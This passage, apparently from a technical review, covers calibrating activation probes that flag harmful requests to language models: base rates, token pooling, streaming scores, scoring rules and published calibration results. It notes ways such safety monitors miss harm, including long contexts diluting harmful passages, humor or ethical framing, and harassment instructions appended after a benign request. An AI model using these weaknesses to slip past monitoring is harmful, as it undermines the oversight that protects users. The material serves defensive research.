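The correction assumes that harmful texts look the same in training and in use, and that harmless texts do too. Saerens and colleagues explain that this requires choosing training examples only by their class. Their example is a medical study that recruits equal numbers of people with and without a disease. Filtering out ambiguous texts breaks this condition because it selects texts by their content within each class.

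The base-rate correction also fails when developers fill the harmless class with texts that resemble attacks. Suppose 90% of harmful requests mention an exploit, both in training and in use, while 30% of harmless requests do so in training but only 0.3% in use. A mention then multiplies the odds of harm by 3 in training but by 300 in use. A probe that used only this feature and was trained on equal classes would give a request that mentions an exploit a score of 75%. If one request in 1,000 is harmful in use, the correction would lower the score to 0.3%, but the true probability would be 23%.

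#### When the base rate is unknown

If the operator doesn't know the new base rate, Saerens and colleagues propose estimating it from unlabeled texts. The operator starts with the training base rate, uses it to correct all the scores, and takes their average as the new estimate. The operator then repeats the correction with each new estimate. The estimates usually settle after a few rounds. This procedure is an instance of the EM algorithm, a general method for fitting models with missing data.

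Saerens and colleagues tested the method on an artificial dataset, with a neural network trained on equal classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, the average estimate was 14.7%. Correcting the scores with this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got by using the true share. An error of this size would be far more damaging for rare harms. Even if the estimate were only one percentage point too high, at 1.1% instead of 0.1%, a raw score of 0.9 would be corrected to 9% instead of 0.9%.

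The method also works only if the scores were well calibrated under the training base rate. If nearly all scores are extremely close to 0 or 1, the correction barely moves them, and the estimated base rate is roughly the share of texts with scores near 1. A probe that scores 1% of harmless texts near 1 would then produce an estimate of at least about 1%, however rare harm is.

### Pooling tokens into one score

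McKenzie and colleagues compared several rules for pooling the logits of a text's tokens into a single logit, including the four below. Here z_t is the logit of token t, and n is the number of tokens.

| Pooling rule | Logit of the whole text |
|---|---|
| Mean | (z₁ + … + z_n) / n |
| Maximum | the largest z_t |
| Softmax-weighted | Σ a_t z_t, with a_t proportional to exp(z_t / φ) |
| Attention | Σ a_t z_t, with a_t proportional to exp(q · h_t) |

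The weights a_t sum to 1. In softmax-weighted pooling, tokens with higher logits get more weight. The temperature φ determines how much more, so the result approaches the maximum when φ is very small and the mean when φ is very large. In attention pooling, q is the probe's second set of weights. For a text with three tokens and logits of −2, −2 and 4, the mean is 0, which gives a score of 0.50, and the maximum is 4, which gives 0.98. The softmax-weighted average with φ = 5, the value McKenzie and colleagues used, is 1.7, which gives 0.85.

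Attention weights can also reduce how much the harmful part of a text counts toward its score. In one example, the high-stakes probe gave the word "jammer" a high logit but put most of its attention on "research" and "purposes", and it classified the text as low-stakes.

#### Long texts

Averaging token logits dilutes a short harmful passage in a long text. Suppose 200 harmful tokens have logits of 6 and the rest have logits of −2. In a text of 400 tokens, the mean is 2 and the score is 0.88. In a text of 900,000 tokens, the mean is almost exactly −2 and the score is 0.12.

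Attention reduces the dilution, but not enough for very long texts. If q · h_t is 5 higher for one token than for all the others, its weight before normalization is about 148 times that of each other token. That token gets 60% of the total weight in a text of 100 tokens, but less than 0.02% in a text of 900,000.

Taking the maximum over tokens avoids dilution but makes the score rise as the text gets longer. Suppose every token in a harmless text has a logit drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2. A typical token then scores 0.02. The table shows how the maximum changes with the length of the text.

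| Number of tokens | Expected maximum logit | Corresponding score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.9 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 0.98 |
| 100,000 | 4.8 | 0.99 |

Among equally harmless texts, longer ones tend to have a higher maximum token score. The maximum over n tokens grows roughly as the standard deviation of the token scores times √(2 log n), so it never levels off. No single function of the maximum can correct this, because a score of 0.92 would be unremarkable for a text of 1,000 tokens but unusually high for one of 10.

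In real texts, nearby tokens have related activations, so there are fewer independent chances for a high logit and the drift is slower. Alfano and colleagues' probe, for example, flags a conversation if any chunk crosses its threshold. It flagged 0.80% of chunks in harmless conversations but 5.44% of the conversations themselves. The test conversations have about 19 scored chunks on average. If harmless conversations had this average length and errors were independent, the probe would have flagged about 14% of them, so false alarms seem to cluster in certain conversations.

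Kramár and colleagues measured both problems in probes that detect cyberattack requests. They trained the probes below and set their cutoffs on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Their MultiMax probe has several sets of weights, called heads, and adds up the maximum from each.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
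|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, trained with attention pooling | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Maximum of attention averages over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The last design takes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 tokens, then the maximum over all windows. A harmful passage can fill a window however long the rest of the text is, and one stray token has less effect than in a plain maximum. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts did about as well, missing 1.3% of attacks with 1.2% false alarms, but training cost 22 times as much. The same cutoff can mean very different things for short and long texts.

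### Scores for unfinished texts

To stop a harmful answer midway, an operator needs a score after every token, but the training labels may describe only the whole exchange between the user and the model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe training a linear probe for this purpose at Anthropic. They smoothed the logits and changed the loss.

The smoothed logit at token t is the average of the latest 16 logits:

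z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

With a 16-token average, a single token whose logit is 16 points too high raises the smoothed logit by only 1 point. If the noise is independent across tokens, averaging cuts its standard deviation to a quarter. In the example of 100,000 harmless tokens, the expected maximum logit falls from 4.8 to at most −1.8, and the corresponding score from 0.99 to 0.14. Averaging also delays the score's response. If the token logits jump from −4 to 4 when a harmful passage begins, the smoothed score reaches 0.5 after 8 tokens and its full value after 16.

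Cunningham and colleagues found that a window of about 16 tokens worked best and much longer windows did worse. When the probe is in use, they replace the window with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit into a running value, so the software stores only one number between tokens.

Their loss compares the score at every position with the label of the whole exchange, but gives more weight to positions with higher logits:

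L = Σ w_t · CE(y, σ(z̄_t)), with w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

Here y is the label, CE is cross-entropy, σ is the sigmoid function and τ is a temperature, set to 1. The sums run over all positions with a full window of 16 tokens.

To justify the weights, they consider two exchanges that begin with the same harmless passage, but only one later becomes harmful. With equal weights, the loss over the shared passage is lowest at a score of 0.5. This is the correct forecast, because half of the exchanges that begin this way end up harmful. But the passage itself is harmless, so an operator who acts on scores during the answer would not want to treat it as suspicious.

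With the softmax weights, the probe can score the shared passage near 0 with almost no increase in the loss. Suppose the harmful exchange has 100 positions with a logit of −4 followed by 100 with a logit of 4. With equal weights, the average loss is 2.0, nearly all of it from the harmless opening. The softmax weights give each opening position about 1/3,000 the weight of each later one, which reduces the loss to 0.02.

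The same softmax weights also increase the loss from isolated false alarms. If a harmless exchange has 199 positions with a logit of −4 and one with a logit of 4, its loss is 0.04 with equal weights but 3.8 with the softmax weights, because the one high position gets 94% of the weight. Training therefore lowers the peaks in harmless texts, which counteracts the upward drift of the maximum, at least for texts about as long as those in the training data.

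A score partway through an answer then reflects the text so far and no longer forecasts how the exchange will end. A score of 0.02, for example, means roughly that the text so far contains little sign of harm, not that 2% of exchanges that begin this way become harmful. As τ approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy on the highest score in the text. Training then fits that score to the label, which links it to a frequency, while the scores at other positions have no such link. Alfano and colleagues use a similar loss with a temperature of 0.1, close to this limit.

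Cunningham and colleagues also tried a loss that uses the highest score so far at every position. That score can never fall, which suits a system that ends the answer at the first flag. This loss performed worse than the softmax-weighted one, and they note that it can be hard to optimize because only the highest-scoring position affects the probe's weights. Probes with both smoothing and softmax weighting let through the fewest attacks, and probes with neither let through the most. They compared the probes at cutoffs that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so these results measure how well the probes separate attacks from ordinary conversations.

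Labelling shorter passages reduces the mismatch between the label and the unfinished text. Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes with either one label per chunk or one label per conversation, and measured AUROC over false-alarm rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5. At one of three learning rates, probes trained on chunk labels scored 0.90 for finding harmful requests and 0.86 for finding harmful assistance, compared with 0.64 and 0.61 for probes trained on conversation labels. Conversation labels were slightly better for detecting whether a conversation contained any harm, at 0.96 against 0.95. The other two learning rates gave the same pattern.

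## Proper scoring rules and measures of calibration

Weights that are too large, filtered labels, a changed base rate and pooling over tokens can all make a harm score an inaccurate estimate of the probability of harm. To measure this inaccuracy, a developer needs a scoring rule, which assigns a penalty to each score given the text's true label. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty.

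Let ℓ(p, y) be the penalty for a score of p when the label is y, and let q be the true probability of harm. The expected penalty is

L(p, q) = q · ℓ(p, 1) + (1 − q) · ℓ(p, 0)

The rule is proper if L(q, q) ≤ L(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the same definition for rewards, with the inequality reversed.

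### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the score and the label, (p − y)². Three lines show that it is strictly proper:

L(p, q) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term of the last line does not depend on the score, and the first is 0 only when p = q.

Some penalties that look just as sensible are not proper. If the penalty is the absolute difference |p − y|, a text with a 70% chance of being harmful has an expected penalty of 0.42 at a score of 0.7 but only 0.30 at a score of 1, so minimizing it would produce polarized scores even with unlimited data. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, since every score above 0.5 does equally well for that text.

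The log score, −log p or −log(1 − p) depending on the label, is the cross-entropy loss under another name. The derivative of its expected value is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is 0 only when p = q, so the log score is strictly proper too. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes:

| Score of a harmless text | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
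| 0.99 | 0.980 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Raising the probe's score for a harmless text from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.018 to that text's Brier score and 2.3 to its log score. A single harmless text with a score of exactly 1 makes the average log score infinite. A few labeling errors can therefore account for most of the log score of a probe whose scores are mostly near 0 or 1, while each error adds at most 1 to the sum of Brier penalties.

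The log score is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors about rare harms. Suppose 1% of requests of one type are harmful, but a probe gives every request of that type a score of 0.001. This error raises the expected Brier score by 0.00008, the same amount as scoring requests at 0.509 when 50% are harmful. It raises the expected log score by 0.014, almost 90 times as much as the second error does.

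Gneiting and Raftery explain such differences between scoring rules in terms of decisions. In their account, an operator acts on scores above a cutoff c, with a loss of c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss. Averaging the loss over all cutoffs from 0 to 1, with equal weight, gives half the Brier score. Weighting each cutoff by 1 / (c(1 − c)) instead gives the log score. A cutoff of 0.01 then counts about 25 times as much as a cutoff of 0.5.

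### Why cross-entropy still produces overconfident probes

Minimizing cross-entropy makes probes overconfident even though cross-entropy is strictly proper. Properness concerns the expected penalty over the whole population of texts, where texts with the same activation can have different labels. Training minimizes the average penalty over a finite sample, where each activation usually occurs once, with one label. The penalty for a text labeled 1 is lowest at a score of 1, even if only 70% of texts like it are harmful.

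If seven of ten nearly identical training texts are harmful and the probe has to give all ten the same score, the best choice is 0.7, with an average log score of 0.61. With thousands of dimensions, however, the probe can use accidental differences between the texts to score the seven at 0.99 and the three at 0.01, which lowers the average log score to 0.01. In new texts of the same kind, these differences are unrelated to harm. If the probe gives 0.99 to a random 70% of them and 0.01 to the rest, its average log score is 1.94, about three times as bad as a constant 0.7.

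In the model that Bai and colleagues analyze, the true weights minimize the expected loss over the population, but the weights that minimize the loss on a sample give overconfident predictions. Gneiting and Raftery say only that the best fit on a sample approaches the truth as the sample grows. A probe with about as many weights as training texts is far from that large-sample limit.

More flexible probes can fit more of the accidental patterns in their training data. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared probes that predict whether a language model answers correctly, using 600 training examples and 400 test examples per subject area. Small neural networks had higher calibration error than linear probes in every area, which the paper attributes mainly to overfitting. Switching from the log score to the Brier score would not prevent overfitting, because (p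 − y)² on a training text is also lowest when the probe's output p equals the label y.

### Using proper scores on held-out data

The average penalty on texts not used to train or choose the probe is an unbiased estimate of the expected penalty, and inflated logits raise this average. A developer can therefore use the held-out log score or Brier score, rather than accuracy, to decide when to stop training and how strongly to regularize the weights.

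Choosing a model by a proper score still means compromising between calibration and class separation. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) found that a classifier is generally best calibrated at a different training step from the one where it best separates the classes. They proved a similar result for the strength of the penalty in logistic regression. They propose fitting a temperature after each pass through the data, stopping where the held-out loss is lowest with that correction applied, and keeping the correction.

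Proper scores are also useful for fitting recalibration maps. *LProp* (2026) compares several ways to predict an AI agent's failures, some of which output risk scores that are not probabilities. For each method, it fits a sigmoid with a slope and an intercept by minimizing the log loss on 103 to 123 development examples. This makes the methods' Brier scores comparable.

Comparing probes by Brier score is only fair on the same test texts, because the score depends heavily on the base rate. If the share of harmful texts is π, giving every text a score of π yields a Brier score of π(1 − π). That is 0.25 when half the texts are harmful but about 0.001 when one in 1,000 is. In the second case, a probe with a Brier score of 0.002 has about twice the error of the constant score, even though 0.002 may look excellent.

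Gros and Devanbu (2025) adjust the Brier score for the base rate π in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, which studies probes that find faulty lines in AI-written code. Their skill score, 1 − Brier / (π(1 − π)), is 0 for always forecasting π and 1 for perfect forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, although for this one the problem becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

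### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

A Brier score of 0.2 does not show whether a probe is miscalibrated or simply unable to tell the texts apart. Murphy's decomposition, from 1973, separates the two. Group the texts by score, and let p_k be the score of group k, n_k the number of texts in it and o_k the share of them that are harmful. With N texts in total,

Brier = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − π)² + π(1 − π)

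The three terms of the Brier score are calibration error, resolution and uncertainty. Calibration error is the average squared gap between a score and the frequency of harm among examples given that score, so lower is better. Resolution is how much that frequency varies from one score to another, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate of harm.

The formula follows from the proof that the Brier score is proper. Within a group, the average penalty is (p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k). *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) uses the law of total variance to show that the average of o_k(1 − o_k) over all texts is the uncertainty minus the resolution.

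In the earlier example, ten texts form groups of four, two and four, in which 25%, 50% and 75% of the texts are harmful. The graded probe's scores equal these shares, while the polarized probe gives the groups scores of 0.01, 0.97 and 0.99. Both probes have an uncertainty of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a resolution of (4 × 0.25² + 2 × 0² + 4 × 0.25²) / 10 = 0.05. The polarized probe's calibration error is (4 × 0.24² + 2 × 0.47² + 4 × 0.24²) / 10 = 0.09.

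| Scores | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded probe, ten texts | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Polarized probe, ten texts | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Constant 0.5, ten texts | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Polarized probe, 100 clear texts | 0 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

A constant score equal to the base rate is calibrated, but its resolution is 0. The polarized probe does worse than this constant on the ten texts, although it ranks them fairly well. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that forecasts beat the constant only if their resolution is larger than their calibration error.

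The last row comes from a different set of 100 texts, in which nearly every case is clear. The probe gives 50 texts a score of 0.02, and one of them is harmful. It gives the other 50 a score of 0.98, and 49 of them are harmful. The scores are all close to 0 or 1, and they match the frequencies exactly. Polarized scores are correct when the activations distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones almost every time, and moving those scores toward 0.5 would make them worse.

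A histogram can't show whether scores near 0 and 1 are justified. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested text classifiers that detect prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override a language model's instructions. These classifiers aren't probes, but they output the same kind of score. The best one had an AUROC of 0.998 on ordinary test data. On 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks or discuss security, one trained copy of it gave 62.8% a score of at most 0.1 and 32.1% a score of at least 0.9. Because this set contains no harmful prompts, uncertainty and resolution are both 0, so the entire Brier score is calibration error, which is at least 0.321 × 0.9² = 0.26.

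Resolution also misses some errors because it ignores whether predictions point in the right direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that is always exactly wrong. Its resolution is as high as possible, and only its calibration error, which is 1, reveals the problem.

According to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), all strictly proper scores, including the log score, have a similar decomposition. On the ten texts, the average log score is 0.59 for the graded probe, 0.69 for the constant and 1.28 for the polarized probe. The polarized probe is much further behind than under the Brier score because the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

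Real probes rarely give two texts the same score, so the groups in Murphy's formula would contain one text each. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes a method that avoids this problem by comparing the Brier scores of the raw scores, the recalibrated scores, and a constant equal to the base rate. The method estimates the calibration error as the drop in Brier score from the raw scores to the recalibrated scores, and the resolution as the drop from the constant to the recalibrated scores.

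In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) trained a linear and a nonlinear probe to predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Recalibration lowered the linear probe's Brier score from 0.198 to 0.184 and the nonlinear probe's from 0.202 to 0.196. The size of each drop estimates the probe's calibration error, which was larger for the linear probe (0.014 against 0.006). But the linear probe had higher resolution, because its Brier score was lower after recalibration.

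### Expected calibration error

Papers on machine learning more often report the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst bins the texts as for a reliability diagram and computes

ECE = Σ (n_m/N) · |average score in bin m − share harmful in bin m|

For the polarized probe on the ten texts, the lowest bin holds four texts with a gap of 0.24 and the highest holds six with a gap of 0.32, so the ECE is 0.29. This is easy to interpret, since it means the scores are off by 29 percentage points on average, but the measure has several weaknesses.

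ECE depends on the choice of bins, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Suppose half the texts in the lowest bin score 0.002 and half score 0.098, and 5% of each half are harmful. The average score and the share of harmful texts are both 0.05, so the gap is 0, although the lower score understates the risk by a factor of 25. With bins half as wide, the gap would be 0.048 in each bin. Such errors are especially important for rare but severe harms.

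When scores are polarized, the crowded bins at the ends also dominate the expected calibration error (ECE). If 98% of texts are in the end bins with a gap of 0.005, and the other 2% are in the middle with a gap of 0.3, the ECE is only 0.011. A score of 0.6 could then correspond to a 30% or a 90% chance of harm, although a developer who saw only the ECE might conclude that the scores are accurate to about one percentage point.

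ECE is also easy to game. Giving each of the ten texts a score of 0.5 yields an ECE of 0. Gros and Devanbu call this "bucket collapse" and note that recalibration sometimes causes it by accident, when the fitted map sends all scores to nearly the same value. Even without a collapse, choosing a probe by its ECE can favor the one with less resolution. Shi and colleagues' nonlinear probe had a lower ECE than the linear probe both before recalibration (0.125 against 0.141) and after it (0.039 against 0.072), but the linear probe had the lower Brier score both times.

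Pooling data from several sources can hide errors, just as wide bins do. Shi and colleagues also recalibrated the confidence of commercial language models, using one map for all datasets. The ECE on the pooled data fell to between 0.04 and 0.09, but within individual datasets it stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. A harm probe could similarly have a low ECE across all traffic while overestimating the risk of security questions and underestimating that of medical ones.

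An easy test set can make overconfident scores look well calibrated. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked language models to compare pairs of answers and state their confidence in each verdict. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.188 on a hard benchmark and 0.038 on an easier one. The researchers attribute such differences to the models' higher accuracy on the easier benchmark, where confident verdicts are usually right.

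### Alternatives to fixed bins

Bins that each hold the same number of texts avoid gaps based on only a handful of cases. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, use 20 such bins. This gives more detail where scores are crowded, so it could separate the scores of 0.002 and 0.098, but it gives little detail in the middle. Among 10,000 texts with 200 scores between the extremes, each bin holds 500 texts, so those 200 could all fall in one bin with 300 others. Kissling and colleagues also point out that a constant guess can still have an error of 0 by this measure.

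The Kuiper statistic measures calibration without bins. An analyst sorts the texts by score and keeps a running total of label minus score, divided by the number of texts. If the scores are calibrated, the total stays close to 0. The total rises over any range where the scores are too low and falls where they are too high. The statistic is the difference between the highest and lowest values of the total. Radharapu and colleagues found it more stable than ECE, but they weight each text by its score to emphasize confident verdicts. For a harm probe, texts with scores close to 0 would then have almost no effect on the result, including the occasional dangerous one.

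#### Calibration slope and intercept

A calibration slope and intercept show what kind of error a probe makes. The analyst fits a logistic regression on held-out data, with the probe's logit z as the only input:

log-odds of harm = a + b · z

Calibrated scores have an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means the logits are too spread out. For example, if a probe's weight vector is twice as long as it should be and nothing else is wrong, the slope is 0.5. If a probe is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests but used where one request in 1,000 is harmful, and nothing else is wrong, the intercept is −6.9. For the polarized probe on the ten texts, the slope is 0.21 and the intercept is −0.17, so its logits are almost five times as spread out as they should be.

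The calibration slope and intercept describe a straight line, so they can miss nonlinear errors. A probe that is overconfident at high scores and underconfident at moderate ones could have a slope near 1, but a reliability diagram would show both errors.

#### Sampling error

All of these measures are estimated from a limited number of texts. If 14 of the 20 texts in a bin are harmful, the observed share is 70%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the bin is too small to show whether the correct score is 0.5 or 0.8. Very low scores require far more data to check. If none of 1,000 texts that score near 0 are harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, so the sample is too small to confirm a score of 0.001.

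Chance errors don't average out in ECE because the formula takes the absolute value of each gap. Even for a perfectly calibrated probe, a bin of 20 texts with a true rate of 50% has an expected gap of about 0.09. Berta and colleagues cite earlier work showing that binned estimates are biased and do not necessarily converge to the true calibration error. The same probe can therefore appear worse calibrated when it is tested on fewer texts.

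A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for almost any of these measures, though it doesn't remove the bias of ECE. The analyst draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, recomputes the measure and repeats this many times. Shire and Kim used 10,000 such draws for their main results. When comparing two probes, the analyst should compute both scores on each draw and take the difference, because a draw with many hard texts affects both. Passages from the same conversation are not independent, so the analyst should draw whole conversations.

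### Why AUROC cannot detect miscalibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every logit or subtracting 6.9 from each one does not change it. On the ten texts, the graded and polarized probes have the same AUROC but Brier scores of 0.20 and 0.29. In *LProp*, the recalibration maps all have positive slopes, so they can change the Brier scores but not the AUROC. A developer who reports AUROC together with a proper score and a reliability diagram can distinguish a probe that ranks texts badly from one that ranks them well but scores them on the wrong scale.

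AUROC gives little information about the scale of a classifier's scores, as the prompt-injection classifiers show. Shire and Kim trained their best model five times, changing only the random seed. The AUROC averaged 0.998 and varied by less than 0.001, but the cutoff that best balanced precision and recall on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Performance was nearly the same over a wide range of cutoffs, so the choice of cutoff hardly affected a yes-or-no flag. But an operator who interpreted those cutoffs as probabilities of harm would have assigned almost the same boundary a 1% risk in one copy of the model and a 90% risk in another.

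## How well calibrated probes are before correction

When raw sigmoid scores are measured, some probes are overconfident, some give scores that are too low across the whole range, and a few match the observed frequencies about as closely as the test data can show. These results are more varied than the common claim that probes are overconfident, though the theory of logistic regression does give reasons to expect overconfidence.

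### Harm probes

Few papers measure the calibration of harm probes directly. Most report AUROC or error rates at a chosen cutoff, as Alfano, Kramár and their colleagues do. But McKenzie and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for their Attention, Softmax and Mean probes on six test datasets, which include chatbot conversations, medical records, doctor-patient dialogues and statements about mental health.

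Most of the curves lie above the diagonal at both low and high scores, so the probes tend to understate the stakes relative to GPT-4o's labels rather than being overconfident. The paper doesn't report an ECE, so the size of the error is hard to compare with other studies.

Calibration was worst on the doctor-patient dialogues and the mental health statements, probably for different reasons. The dialogue test set has only 86 texts, so ten bins would average fewer than nine texts each. In a bin of nine texts with a true rate of 50%, the observed share differs from that rate by about 14 percentage points on average, even if the probe is perfectly calibrated. McKenzie and colleagues also attribute the dialogue set's poor calibration curve to its small bins.

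The mental health set has 540 texts, so less of the error there comes from chance. The probes were also worse at ranking these texts than almost all the language models in the comparison. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes had not robustly learned what "high-stakes" means in this dataset.

Most of those language models were also poorly calibrated on these datasets, whether the researchers prompted them or fine-tuned them on the probes' training texts.

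Some of the probes' known weaknesses would make their scores too low. McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand and found that humor could lower the score of a high-stakes request. Ethical-sounding language could have the same effect, as in a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering". Instructions for harassing people scored lower when they followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. The word "minor", as in "minor wound", sometimes lowered the score of a serious situation. The word "emergency" had the opposite effect in the food delivery question. The low scores fit the direction of the curves, but the prompts were written to fool a probe, so they can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur in the test datasets.

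### Probes that predict correct answers

There is more evidence on probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model that answers questions about future events and states how likely its answer is to be right. They trained probes on the model's activations for about 52,000 questions, setting aside a tenth for validation. They tested the probes on ten forecasts for each of 302 other questions.

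The best probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76, so they ranked the forecasts equally well. The model was overconfident when its stated confidence was above 0.5. Answers it called 93% likely were right 70% of the time, and those it called 75% likely were right 44% of the time. The probe's calibration curve stayed close to the diagonal over the whole range.

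An ECE of 0.044 may be almost as low as this test can measure. A perfectly calibrated probe with scores spread evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.02 if all 3,020 forecasts were independent, and about 0.06 if the ten forecasts for each question were always right or wrong together. The actual value is probably in between. But Sarfati and colleagues trained 756 probes, covering 36 layers, three designs and seven points in the model's reasoning, and evaluated them all on the same test questions. They say they chose this probe's design because it had the top result, so its ECE may be somewhat optimistic.

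They avoided this problem for two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, by choosing the probes on separate validation data. The probes had an ECE of 0.054 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.102 for GLM-4.5-Air. The models' stated confidence was much less well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.287 and 0.255.

### The number of examples

Calibration error also varies widely across datasets, even with the same method. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict a model's success rate on a question before the model answers it. To check the probes, they sampled 100 answers to each test question and counted how many were correct. Across seven sets of questions and three language models, the probes' ECE ranged from 0.008 to 0.146.

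| Questions | Training questions | Test questions | ECE across three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12,000 | 500 | 0.015–0.046 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7,473 | 1,319 | 0.008–0.032 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 7,473 | 1,000 | 0.028–0.031 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 1,531 | 1,000 | 0.016–0.050 |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 918 | 90 | 0.053–0.112 |
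| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 348 | 198 | 0.065–0.146 |

The two sets with the fewest training questions had the highest errors, but they also had the fewest test questions. With 90 test questions, even a perfectly calibrated probe could have an ECE of up to about 0.10 by chance, so the AIME results are weak evidence about the probes. For GPQA, chance would account for at most about 0.07, but two of the three models had errors about twice as large. For one of those two models, Qwen3-8B, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the model's success rates was −0.01. That probe had learned nothing useful from the 348 training questions, but its scores still varied from question to question.

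The MMLU results are better than the theory of separable data might suggest, given that there were fewer training questions than activation dimensions (2,880 or 4,096, depending on the model). One possible reason for the low error is that the labels are success rates, which can take values between 0 and 1. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the loss for that question is lowest at a score of 0.7, so larger weights do not always reduce it. This protection is only partial, because many of the success rates in the study are close to 0 or 1, and harm probes with binary labels do not have it.

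The seventh set, SimpleQA, consists of factual questions that the three models answered correctly only 2% to 4% of the time. The ECE was low, between 0.010 and 0.056, but for two of the models it was higher than the success rate, so a constant score of 0 would have had a lower ECE. The same could happen with a harm probe when harmful requests are rare.

### Clear and mixed cases

Some of the lowest calibration errors come from a task in which the two classes hardly overlap. Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, trained probes to distinguish AI-written text from human writing. With 1,500 training texts and 500 test texts of each of four types (scientific papers, Reddit posts, Yelp reviews and news), the ECE was between 0.000 and 0.010.

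The probes' AUROC was above 0.999 on all four types, so scores near 0 and 1 were justified. If a probe gave every AI-written text a score of 0.99 and every human text 0.01, its ECE would be 0.01. These results are therefore weak evidence about calibration on texts that are hard to classify.

Quaremba and colleagues rescaled the weights to length 1 and used the resulting projections as scores, so their results provide little evidence about whether training gives the weights the right length. A projection can be any number, so its ECE depends on how the analyst converts it to a value between 0 and 1. They describe their analysis as small-scale.

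Human texts edited by an AI are harder to classify. In a separate experiment, Quaremba and colleagues used two cutoffs to sort texts into human, AI-edited and AI-written. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.98 for AI-written texts but about 0.76 for AI-edited ones. A calibration test without such mixed cases can overstate how well a probe would do on real traffic. The high-stakes test sets have a similar gap because McKenzie and colleagues removed the texts with middling stakes.

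### Linear and nonlinear probes

Two studies had conflicting results on whether nonlinear probes are worse calibrated than linear ones. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, probes that were small neural networks had higher calibration error than linear probes in every subject area. But Shi and colleagues' nonlinear probe had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than their linear one, both before and after Platt scaling, which rescales the logits using a fitted slope and intercept.

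Overfitting could explain part of the difference, because the first study had only 600 training examples per subject area. More data or stricter limits on the weights would reduce the overfitting.

A narrow spread of scores could also lower a probe's ECE. In Shi and colleagues' study, the nonlinear probe separated correct from incorrect answers less well, as its higher Brier score after recalibration shows. If its scores also stayed closer to the overall success rate, they would tend to have smaller calibration errors, which would partly explain its low ECE.

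Platt scaling can correct only miscalibration that is linear in the logits. The linear probe's remaining ECE of 0.072 could therefore come from nonlinear miscalibration, from differences between the fitting and test data, or from chance.

Other results also suggest that nonlinearity alone doesn't determine calibration. Yang and colleagues found that two-layer networks performed no differently from linear probes. In the forecasting study, Sarfati and colleagues found that attention probes were persistently overconfident, while covariance probes ranked forecasts equally well and were much better calibrated.

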